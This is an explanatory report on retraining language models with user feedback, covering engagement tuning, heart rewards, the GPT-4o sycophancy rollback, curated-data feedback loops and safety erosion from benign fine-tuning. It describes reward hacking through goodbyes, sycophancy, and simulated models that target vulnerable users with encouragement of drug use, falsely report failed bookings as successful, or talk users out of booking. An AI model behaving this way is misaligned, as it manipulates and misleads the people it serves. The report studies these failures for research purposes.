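Repeated rounds reduced several faults. An AI judge marked the model as breaking its character instructions in 26.6% of test chats at version 2 and 5.8% at version 8. Meta also traced a tendency to answer Hindi speakers in English to the reward model, which scored English responses higher. After Meta added preference pairs and training examples, failures on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Ordinary performance improved less, and at version 15 the model still matched the language of Hindi users only about 86% of the time.

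Some published improvements partly regain performance lost earlier. Nie and colleagues highlight a rise in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8% between versions 2 and 7, but the Llama model they started from had scored 87.5% on the same benchmark. Their figures for needless refusals on user traffic are inconsistent. They write that the rate fell from over 20% to under 5%, but their table gives 48.8% at version 9 and 20.4% at version 15.

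Training for engagement also reduced the model's general abilities. The table compares the original Llama model with three versions, in percent of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Original Llama | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |

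The losses rose and fell between rounds rather than growing steadily. Those in mathematics and science had peaked by version 2 and then partly reversed, while the loss in programming was largest in this table at version 14. Every version started again from Llama, so a loss in one round did not have to carry over into the next. The mix of training data also changed between versions, so it is hard to say what caused each rise or fall.

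A model can pick up the previous version's stylistic habits from its prompts, even when it starts afresh. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so the policy gained nothing by using them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If the previous version wrote those messages, its habits enter the next version's training data. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

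None of the published results measures whether the changes were good for users. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one purpose of the product and describe safety checks that every version had to pass, but their results cover engagement, preferences, style, refusals and benchmarks. They did not ask users whether they felt more or less lonely, slept worse, came to depend on a character, or were glad of the time they had spent. Engagement does not measure any of this, since someone who gets the help he needs in one message counts as less engaged than someone who sends twenty because he cannot stop.

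## Training on feedback from users

Unlike annotators, users are not trying to label anything, so the developer has to infer a judgement from what they do. Meta used reactions from users of its social chatbot only to help choose training examples. Another Meta team used reactions as a reward, training the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to produce responses that users would react to with a heart.

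### What users supply

Clicks are the simplest signal, but they are rare. Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that they do so for about one message in a thousand. The people who click may also not be typical. If an assistant satisfies 70% of its users, and 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 3% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, then out of every 10,000 users, 70 click up and 90 click down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive. Clicks also depend on the occasion, as hearts cluster in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a goodbye.

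Every user either continues a chat or stops, so this signal is plentiful, but it is ambiguous. A user who leaves after one answer may have got the help they needed or may have given up, and one who sends ten more messages may be making progress or may be stuck. Whether the user returns the following week takes longer to observe, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term behaviour can be much harder to predict from a reply.

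Feedback from accepted and edited suggestions comes mostly from people at work. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use the company's code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, each day, making an average of 273 requests each, according to Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*. That is about 2.7 million requests a day, and users don't have to press a rating button. But a programmer may accept a flawed line because it is quicker to fix than to type, or ignore a good one because they have already started writing their own.

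A user's next message can explain what was wrong with an answer. A tenant who replies, "That deadline doesn't apply where I live," has identified the mistake. Most chats contain nothing so useful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used WildFeedback, a dataset made by filtering WildChat, a public collection of real chats, for complaints, corrections and requests for revision. Only about 3% of WildChat remained. Even a request such as "make it shorter" may express a new wish rather than point to a fault in the answer.

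### Training a model to earn hearts

Han and colleagues collected a million replies from Meta AI and labelled each by whether a user had left a heart. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of replies, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. To prevent this, they raised the share with hearts to 10%. Finding the 100,000 hearts this requires takes about 100 million messages. They then trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. The extra hearts inflate its estimates, so an estimate of 50% corresponds to a chance of about 0.9% in real traffic, but they don't change which of two replies should score higher.

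The reward model predicted users' reactions well. The team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version.

The team next trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model generated four replies and was trained on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

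| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

These gains are large only in relative terms. Per million replies, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts. The test does not show whether the model served people better with the more than 99.8% of replies that got no heart.

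Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The policy also began ending conversations as a shortcut to earning hearts, because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

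Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking, meaning exploitation of flaws in the reward, at a weight of 0.1. A milder form seems to have occurred, though. By their counts, "bye" became nearly three times as common as before, and the model ended its replies with a question about half as often. Some of those questions were routine offers of more help, but the count would also include useful ones, such as asking where a tenant lives.

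The heart model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely reward refusals, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals. The team relied on the safety reward to counter it, yet safety scores still fell in both heart-trained versions. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores, so that a goodbye would earn a reward only where it made sense.

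### Learning from the user's next message

A heart says nothing about which part of an answer was good. Kleine Buening and colleagues devised a method that uses the wording of the user's next message, based on the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. The model calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added as a hint. For token y_i, conversation x and next message o, the training signal is

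A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the tenant replies that the deadline doesn't apply where he lives. If this reply lowers the probability of the word "thirty" from 0.40 to 0.05, A is −2.1 and training makes the word less likely. If it raises the probability of another word in the answer from 0.10 to 0.30, A is +1.1 and training makes that word more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write a better answer. When the user changes the subject, A is close to zero for most tokens.

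Researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 chats from WildFeedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Training Qwen3-8B on unfiltered chats from WildChat produced smaller gains and a slight loss on the difficult prompts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, most of which came from older models, halved its AlpacaEval score, so the benefit did not come from copying those answers.

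The hint affects the model even when the user is wrong. If the tenant wrongly insists that every landlord must repay double, a model inclined to agree with him would assign higher probability to that claim after reading his message. Training could then spread the error to other users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback (a later section covers hostile users).

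Training on one user's valid request can also change answers for users who don't want that change. In an invented example, the tenant replies, "One deadline can't be right for every country. Make it friendlier. And what should I cook tonight?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would split this reply into three parts. The complaint about the deadline is a fix, because any correct answer would need it. Friendliness is a preference that other tenants may not share, and the question about dinner is irrelevant. Only fixes change the model's default answers. The method trains a separate set of parameters on preferences and uses them to decide whether each new draft answer needs an optional refinement.

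For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the parts in real users' replies were fixes, 43% were preferences and 38% were not useful. Training on whole replies risks teaching the model to apply many individual requests generally. With simulated feedback, splitting replies into parts raised Ministral3-14B's average test score from 49.8 to 53.2, while training on whole replies lowered it to 48.7. With real feedback, the model gained about 3.8 points on instruction following and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate rose only 1.1 points on new prompts from the same source as its training data.

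Li and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether users' feedback was relevant, specific, actionable and clear about the problem. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in 50.4% of tasks with real users. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how much a model can learn from ordinary conversation.

### Learning from users' edits

When a programmer corrects a suggestion, her finished code shows what she wanted. Echo, which Dong and colleagues developed at Tencent, records the code before and after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion. It then tracks the code between them until she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The version in place at that point becomes the training target.

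The programmer may have written thirty lines where the tool should have suggested one, so a language model shortens the target to something she could check in seconds. Another check removes invalid code, malicious patterns and passwords. In some examples the tool should suggest nothing, because the programmer was deleting code or moving around the file. The team used a set of 50,000 examples for most of its training, with one of these empty targets for every ten that contained code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the tool's model to produce the targets.

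Over five months, as the team improved the method, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the habits of Tencent's staff. But the share of all new code inside the company that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the increase in acceptance may come from shorter or less frequent suggestions, which training on empty examples could encourage.

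A programmer's acceptance of generated code does not show that the code is good. A programmer in a hurry may leave a crude workaround in place, and Dong and colleagues list distinguishing such workarounds from proper solutions as an open problem. But the programmer at least has a reason to fix code that fails to run. A tenant who edits a letter drafted by a chatbot has less protection, because he can correct its tone but not an error about a legal rule he doesn't know.

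### Small models that learn every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when errors in reading feedback accumulate. The experiments covered 127 runs of up to a year, using simulated users and models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most runs the task was to buy a requested product in a simulated online shop, scored from 0 to 100.

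When the judge had access to the true result, the models' scores rose from about 13 points to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved and then declined. Five of these models, which also received the user's words, ran for a year and averaged 5 points at the end.

Kongsilp then had a separate model, which stayed fixed during the run, judge each attempt only by the user's reaction. One version of this model treated politeness as praise. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the assistant had bought nothing, because the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying." In three of the five runs with this version, the assistant trained on one to three such failures on the first night and mostly stopped buying anything. It scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

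An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs reached 53 to 60 points after two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so the models had only about two attempts a day to learn from. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, and Kongsilp does not know why.

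Users' reactions, even when read correctly, are an unreliable measure of success when users can't see the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. Of the conversations the judge accepted, 80% were failures, and the customer had typically thanked the agent in these. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks the larger models completed fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, for models trained only on true successes, so training on failed conversations was not the only problem.

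These models were tiny, most conditions had only three to five runs, and Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers. A single failure that a user thanked the model for would have far less effect on a large model trained on thousands of examples, unless users regularly thank a chatbot for the same kind of failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

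OpenAI meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, citing the second post, reports that the update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Offline evaluations did not catch the problem, and users responded well to the new version in A/B tests. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style, without explicitly telling them to look for sycophancy, and that the favourable A/B results persuaded it to launch. A test of users' immediate approval is a poor check on a model trained partly for that approval, since a flattering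 answer can do well in both training and testing. Users soon complained. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took 24 hours.

OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, how it had tested the update and why it had gone ahead with the release. Its account of the cause is less certain. In the first post, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback, and in the second it argues that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. These explanations are plausible and compatible, but OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. The incident is strong evidence that approval tests can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs data caused it.

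OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. (A later section covers the release tests that developers have adopted since.)

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

In simulations published the previous November, this kind of training had produced behaviour much worse than flattery. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. In each round, it talked with users played by other language models, which then rated its answers. The researchers trained it with KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down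 data.

Researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble. Users wanted support for a harmful habit, were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket through a tool that failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, playing down risks, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

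At first, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. The researchers then cut the share who could be won over to as little as 2% among users seeking support for a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these few from their background descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while it answered nearly everyone else properly. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that hint.

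Training on user feedback can teach a model to give harmful answers to a group as small as 2% of users. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of users approve only of encouragement, even when it is harmful, and the rest approve only of sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice pleases 98% of users, and encouraging everyone pleases 2%, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please them all. Average approval rises by only two points, so the change is easy to miss. In conversations with the 2%, all the feedback rewards the harmful answer, and feedback from other users does not offset this if the model can distinguish the conversations. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

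The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing in standard safety data, but it did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Where the filter rejected most conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

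Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after models learned harmful behaviour from user feedback. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to target particular users, but they don't show how common this would be among real users. They designed the feedback that rewarded harm, and they describe the setting with undecided users as unrealistic. The later live test by Han and colleagues provides some evidence from real users, who rewarded a model that said goodbye too often and scored lower on safety. That test was not designed to look for harm to particular people, and its averages could hide harm to one user in fifty.

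### Approval now and benefit later

Users know their own circumstances and bring real tasks, so a developer who samples from traffic sees each kind of task about as often as it occurs. The volume of user traffic is also hard to match. In a day, Tencent's tool handles nearly twice as many requests as the total human comparisons Meta reported for Llama 2, although few of those requests become useful training examples.

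But the tenant rates an answer before acting on it. Suppose 60% of people who rate the confident answer B approve of it, compared with 45% for answer A, which asks where the tenant lives. Months later, 50% of those who received B have their deposits back, compared with 70% of those who received A. A reward model trained on the ratings would score B higher.

Users returning to a product doesn't prove that it benefits them either. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who liked the assistant from the start may have both clicked and returned more often.

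Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, because people don't take these actions to be polite. The actions come late and can have other causes. Whether a tenant recovers the deposit may depend more on the landlord than on the chatbot, and most tenants will never report what happened. But a developer needs far fewer outcomes to check a model than to train one. If 200 randomly chosen recipients of each answer reported back, the 20-point difference in recovered deposits would have a standard error of about 5 points.

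Developers should weigh a user's approval by how well the user could judge the answer at the time. Users know best whether they wanted a shorter answer or a warmer tone, and a programmer who has run the code has good grounds for her edit. A tenant's approval of an answer that gives a legal deadline he can't check is much weaker evidence. When someone in distress approves of encouragement to act on impulse, the approval may be part of the harm, so a developer should not reward the answer without independent evidence that it helped.

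## Retraining on outputs that users picked

A user can influence a later model without rating anything. The image generator Midjourney gives users four versions of each picture they request, and they can pick one to upscale, or produce in a higher resolution. Researchers collected upscaled images from Midjourney's server on the chat platform Discord into a dataset called JourneyDB, which leaves out the versions that users passed over. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' choices, even though they made them only to get a usable picture.

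The same can happen with text. Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot about his deposit several times and posts the answer he likes best on a forum. A web crawler copies the page, and the answer ends up in a later model's pretraining data. If he chose the confident answer with the false deadline, the later model trains on that answer.

User-curated data of this kind contains only the outputs that users picked. It works like rejection sampling with a person in place of the reward model, except that the developer of the later model may not know that users selected the outputs.

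### How picking changes the next model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this loop leads. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x_k with probability

P(pick x_k) = exp(r(x_k)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

where r is the reward, a score for how much users like an output. With two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model then trains to reproduce the picked outputs. If K is very large, the probability of each output x becomes

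p_next(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the current model's outputs)

Suppose a model makes pictures in two styles, half in each. Users give the first style a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the first style by e, or about 2.7. The table shows the first style's share in percent. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes fresh from the original 50/50 mix.

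| Round | Very many candidates | Four candidates | Very many candidates, half fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 73 | 68 | 62 |
| 2 | 88 | 82 | 66 |
| 3 | 95 | 91 | 67 |
| 5 | 99 | 98 | 67 |

Offering users only four candidates slows the change a little, because a single round of retraining can make an output at most four times as probable as before.

After t rounds with very many candidates, the model's distribution is proportional to p_0(x) × exp(t × r(x)), where p_0 is the original model. The best possible policy in RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t has the same formula. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, since the loop only trains the model on picked outputs and never calculates a reward. In this loop, the number of rounds determines β, rather than a developer as in RLHF, so the penalty gets weaker with every round.

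### Why variety disappears

Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average reward by an amount that depends on how much rewards still vary. Their result concerns exp(r), not r itself:

E_next[exp(r)] ≥ E[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

E is the average over the model's outputs, Var is the variance, and r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. If rewards vary, the average must rise. But it cannot exceed exp(r_max), so the gains over all rounds add up to a finite total, and the variance must shrink to zero. All the outputs then have practically the same reward, which must be r_max because picking never reduces the share of the best outputs.

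The loop therefore ends with only the original model's top-rated outputs. If several outputs tie for the top, they keep their original proportions. The loop can't produce anything better than the original model could.

These theorems describe an idealised process in which everyone shares one reward that never changes, and each model trains on unlimited data and reproduces the picked outputs perfectly.

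### How much real data holds the model in place

Adding fresh data from the original mix keeps the favoured style from taking over completely, as the last column of the table shows. The style's share settles at about 92% if 10% of each round's data is fresh, and at about 53% if 90% is fresh.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value in a loop that keeps adding original data. They also proved a limit on how far the model in this loop can drift, provided picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is a quarter when users see four candidates. They did not prove that the loop converges.

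Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that it does under the same condition. With four candidates, the loop has a single end point if more than 75% of the data comes from the original source. It is still unknown whether the loop always settles with a smaller share. With unlimited candidates, any fixed share of original data, including the 67% in the example, is enough as long as the original model already produces some top-rated outputs.

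They also showed that, without original data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the end point. If the two styles have equal rewards, each keeps its 50% share. If one style's reward is 0.01 higher, its share reaches 73% after 100 rounds and eventually approaches 100%. With half fresh data, the same difference in reward raises its share only to about 50.25%.

Zhao and colleagues model disagreement between people by adding random noise to the shared reward, drawn separately for each candidate. Real people's tastes carry over from one candidate to the next, which can reverse the result. Suppose everyone gives style A a reward of 1, while a fifth of people give style B a 3 and the rest give it a 0. If the two styles start with equal shares, Zhao and colleagues' formula for unlimited candidates gives B 64% of the first round's picks. If each person instead applies one consistent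 taste to all the candidates, B gets 39%. The proof therefore applies better to noisy pickers than to a population divided into lasting groups.

### A classifier that picked images

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their theorems with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a classifier picked among them in place of human users.

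When the classifier rewarded pictures for looking like airplanes, the model ended up making almost only airplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares of the output, roughly equal at first, grew further apart each round while the average reward kept rising. A preference for one quality can thus remove variety in another that nobody was judging. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

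Human pickers could have a similar effect. If people upscale the pictures that look most finished, and the generator happens to draw some kinds of people or places better than others, the next model will show those more often. (Annotators' taste for familiar text could have the same effect on published writing.)

### Retraining without any picking

Models can also lose variety when nobody selects their outputs. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated, indiscriminate training on model outputs causes model collapse, in which models develop irreversible defects and rare material disappears.

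Chance is one reason that retraining can lose a style. If a style makes up 1% of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no examples of the style to learn from. Larger samples can still miss rarer material. A style that makes up one in a million outputs has the same 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. With unlimited data, retraining on unselected outputs would leave every style's share unchanged, but retraining on outputs that users picked would still drive out the less popular styles.

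Shumailov's result depends on discarding earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse is not inevitable, and that developers can mitigate it by letting synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. The web grows in roughly this way, since old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear.

Accumulation is a weaker defence against picking. Suppose each round of the two-style example adds a batch of picked outputs as large as the original data and deletes nothing. The favoured style reaches 78% after five rounds and 84% after ten, and keeps rising. After ten rounds, the original data makes up only one eleventh of the total. To keep the model from drifting further, a developer has to stop the share of original data from falling, by collecting more of it or giving it more weight as the synthetic data grows.

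### Hostile pickers

Some people may pick outputs to damage a model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added a group whose picks follow a different reward from that of ordinary users. They proved that ordinary users' average reward still rises if the covariance between the two rewards is zero or positive. The covariance measures whether outputs that score high on one reward tend to score high on the other. If it is negative, the theorem no longer guarantees a rise, and ordinary users' average reward may fall or oscillate.

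Damage isn't certain when the guarantee fails. In the two-style example with very many candidates, if a fifth of the pickers have exactly the opposite taste from the rest, the style that most users prefer still takes over completely, but more slowly. If two fifths have the opposite taste, that style's share of outputs levels off at about 72%.

Wei and Zhang also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. With the original preference labels, the model generated more and more airplane images. The researchers then reversed 20% of the labels. When they picked these labels at random, the model still generated a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied widely between runs. When they picked the labels to do the most harm, the model ended up generating mainly the classes that users liked least.

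Mixing in real photographs did not solve this, because it pulled the model back towards the original balance of classes but not towards what users wanted. A check of picture quality would not have revealed the problem either, because the pictures looked about as good as before. Developers could filter out unusual picks, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may also remove the honest choices of minorities. In their experiments, Wei and Zhang assume that the attacker knows how many of the hostile picks will reach the training data, which a real attacker might not know.

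### Models that train on each other's outputs

A web crawler collects outputs from many models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* considers two models, each trained on real data, its own picked outputs and the other model's. If enough of the data is real, both models converge. The proof assumes that each model's training loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks.

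With one isolated model, more picking always raises the reward in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. With two, it can lower it. Suppose users of a caption writer like vivid captions, and the ones they pick are more vivid but less accurate. An image generator that trains on those captions makes muddled pictures, and the caption writer then trains on descriptions of muddled pictures, which are dull. If picking directly adds 1.2 points of vividness and the detour through the other model costs 1.5, the captions end up duller than before. (The numerical example in the paper itself breaks the theorem's condition for settling down, but examples that meet it can show the same reversal.)

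In a small experiment with two CIFAR-10 image models, Zhang and colleagues found that adding more user-picked pictures to the training data could raise or lower a model's reward. They used a colour-based formula to simulate the users, who preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. In each round, the researchers added 2,000 picked pictures to the warm model's 8,000 training pictures. The additions raised the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was larger, because the cool model's users had chosen many of the added pictures.

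The result was less dramatic in a test with two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, although each got better at handling the other's kind of text. Shared data may therefore have little effect on a model's test scores when the test covers different material.

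### Preferences that follow the outputs

All of these results hold people's tastes fixed, but people may come to like what they see most often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled this by moving users' preferences a small step towards the model's average output after every round. As evidence that such shifts happen, they cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant changed its users' opinions.

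Researchers have proved that if a model trains only on outputs that users picked, any kind of output can replace all the others once its lead is large enough, and users' preferences end up matching it. Which kind remains depends on where the system starts. However, the proof requires a very large lead: if the kinds of output have nothing in common, the one that remains must already make up more than seven eighths of what the model produces.

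Their experiments show the same outcome from a much lower start. In a CIFAR-10 model whose simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. But these preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the increase came mostly from users repeatedly picking what they already strongly preferred. Changing the speed of adaptation made little difference.

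With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one users had preferred at the start. Wei and colleagues proved that enough real data always leads to a single end point, but their theorem does not cover this experimental result. For users as choosy as the simulated ones, it would allow less than one picked image per ten billion training images, whereas the experiment used one in ten. They note that this condition reflects a worst case.

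Developers can also choose which real data to add. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of outputs or more, and assumed that pictures of these classes were expensive to collect. When half the training data was an even mix of real pictures, all four classes fell below 8% by round 20. When only a third was real, but an algorithm chose the real pictures to favour the classes at risk, all four stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. The total cost was about 7% higher. A developer who knows which classes are disappearing can therefore protect them with fewer real examples, though the researchers did only one run and set the targets in advance.

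### Evidence from real datasets and products

Selected outputs end up in real training data. Besides JourneyDB, Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train image models, in which other researchers found generated pictures. A related dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, contains generated pictures that a reward model selected. That reward model was trained on ratings from another dataset, whose documentation warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds. Ferbach and colleagues think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias.

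None of the five papers follows the effect of users' picks from one released model to the next. Their experiments use small models, and formulas or classifiers pick all the outputs. The closest observation from a product is that Meta's social chatbot learned an emoji habit from earlier messages in its training conversations, but nobody had picked those messages.

Real training also differs from the theory in ways that should slow the loop. People keep publishing new photographs and writing, and developers filter what they collect. Each new generation of models also takes months to arrive, so few rounds have taken place. But a strong preference can have a large effect in few rounds. A 3-point lead in reward raises a style's share from 50% to 95% in one round, while a 1-point lead takes three rounds to do the same.

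A company that shows its users four images and records which one they upscale could measure the effect directly. Suppose watercolours make up 10% of the pictures it generates and 20% of those that users upscale. A model trained only on the upscaled pictures would make 20% watercolours if it matched their mix of styles exactly. If the next release makes 12% on the same prompts, about a fifth of the shift towards watercolours in users' picks may have carried over. To confirm that the picks caused the increase, the company would have to train a second version on randomly chosen outputs and compare the two.

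## How retraining can weaken or subvert safety behaviour

Retraining can repair a model's known faults, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Over several versions, for instance, Meta's social chatbot became much better at staying in character but stayed worse at mathematics than the model it was built from.

Training a model on harmless tasks can reduce its needless refusals but also make it comply with more harmful requests. For *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising texts in German and answering science questions. The model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, while the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 5.8% to 33.5%.

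### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using models that are now obsolete. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that received a highly harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected.

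Researchers have since found the same effect with other data and other kinds of model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that process speech. The text models in these studies are small and openly available, so the results don't show how much safety a leading commercial model would lose.

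Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on their three tasks one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. They tested each model on 240 harmful requests after every task. In all 12 sequences, the model complied with more of these requests at the end than at the start. Llama's final compliance rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the two sequences that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%.

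Nearly two thirds of the rise in Llama's harmful compliance came from the first task. Averaged over the six task orders, the rate went from 5.8% to 23.2% after the first task, 29.7% after the second and 33.5% after the third. A developer who restarts from the same original model in every round, as Meta did, would avoid the later increases but not the first, which was the largest. The rounds in this experiment contained no safety data or preference labels, whereas most developers' rounds include both.

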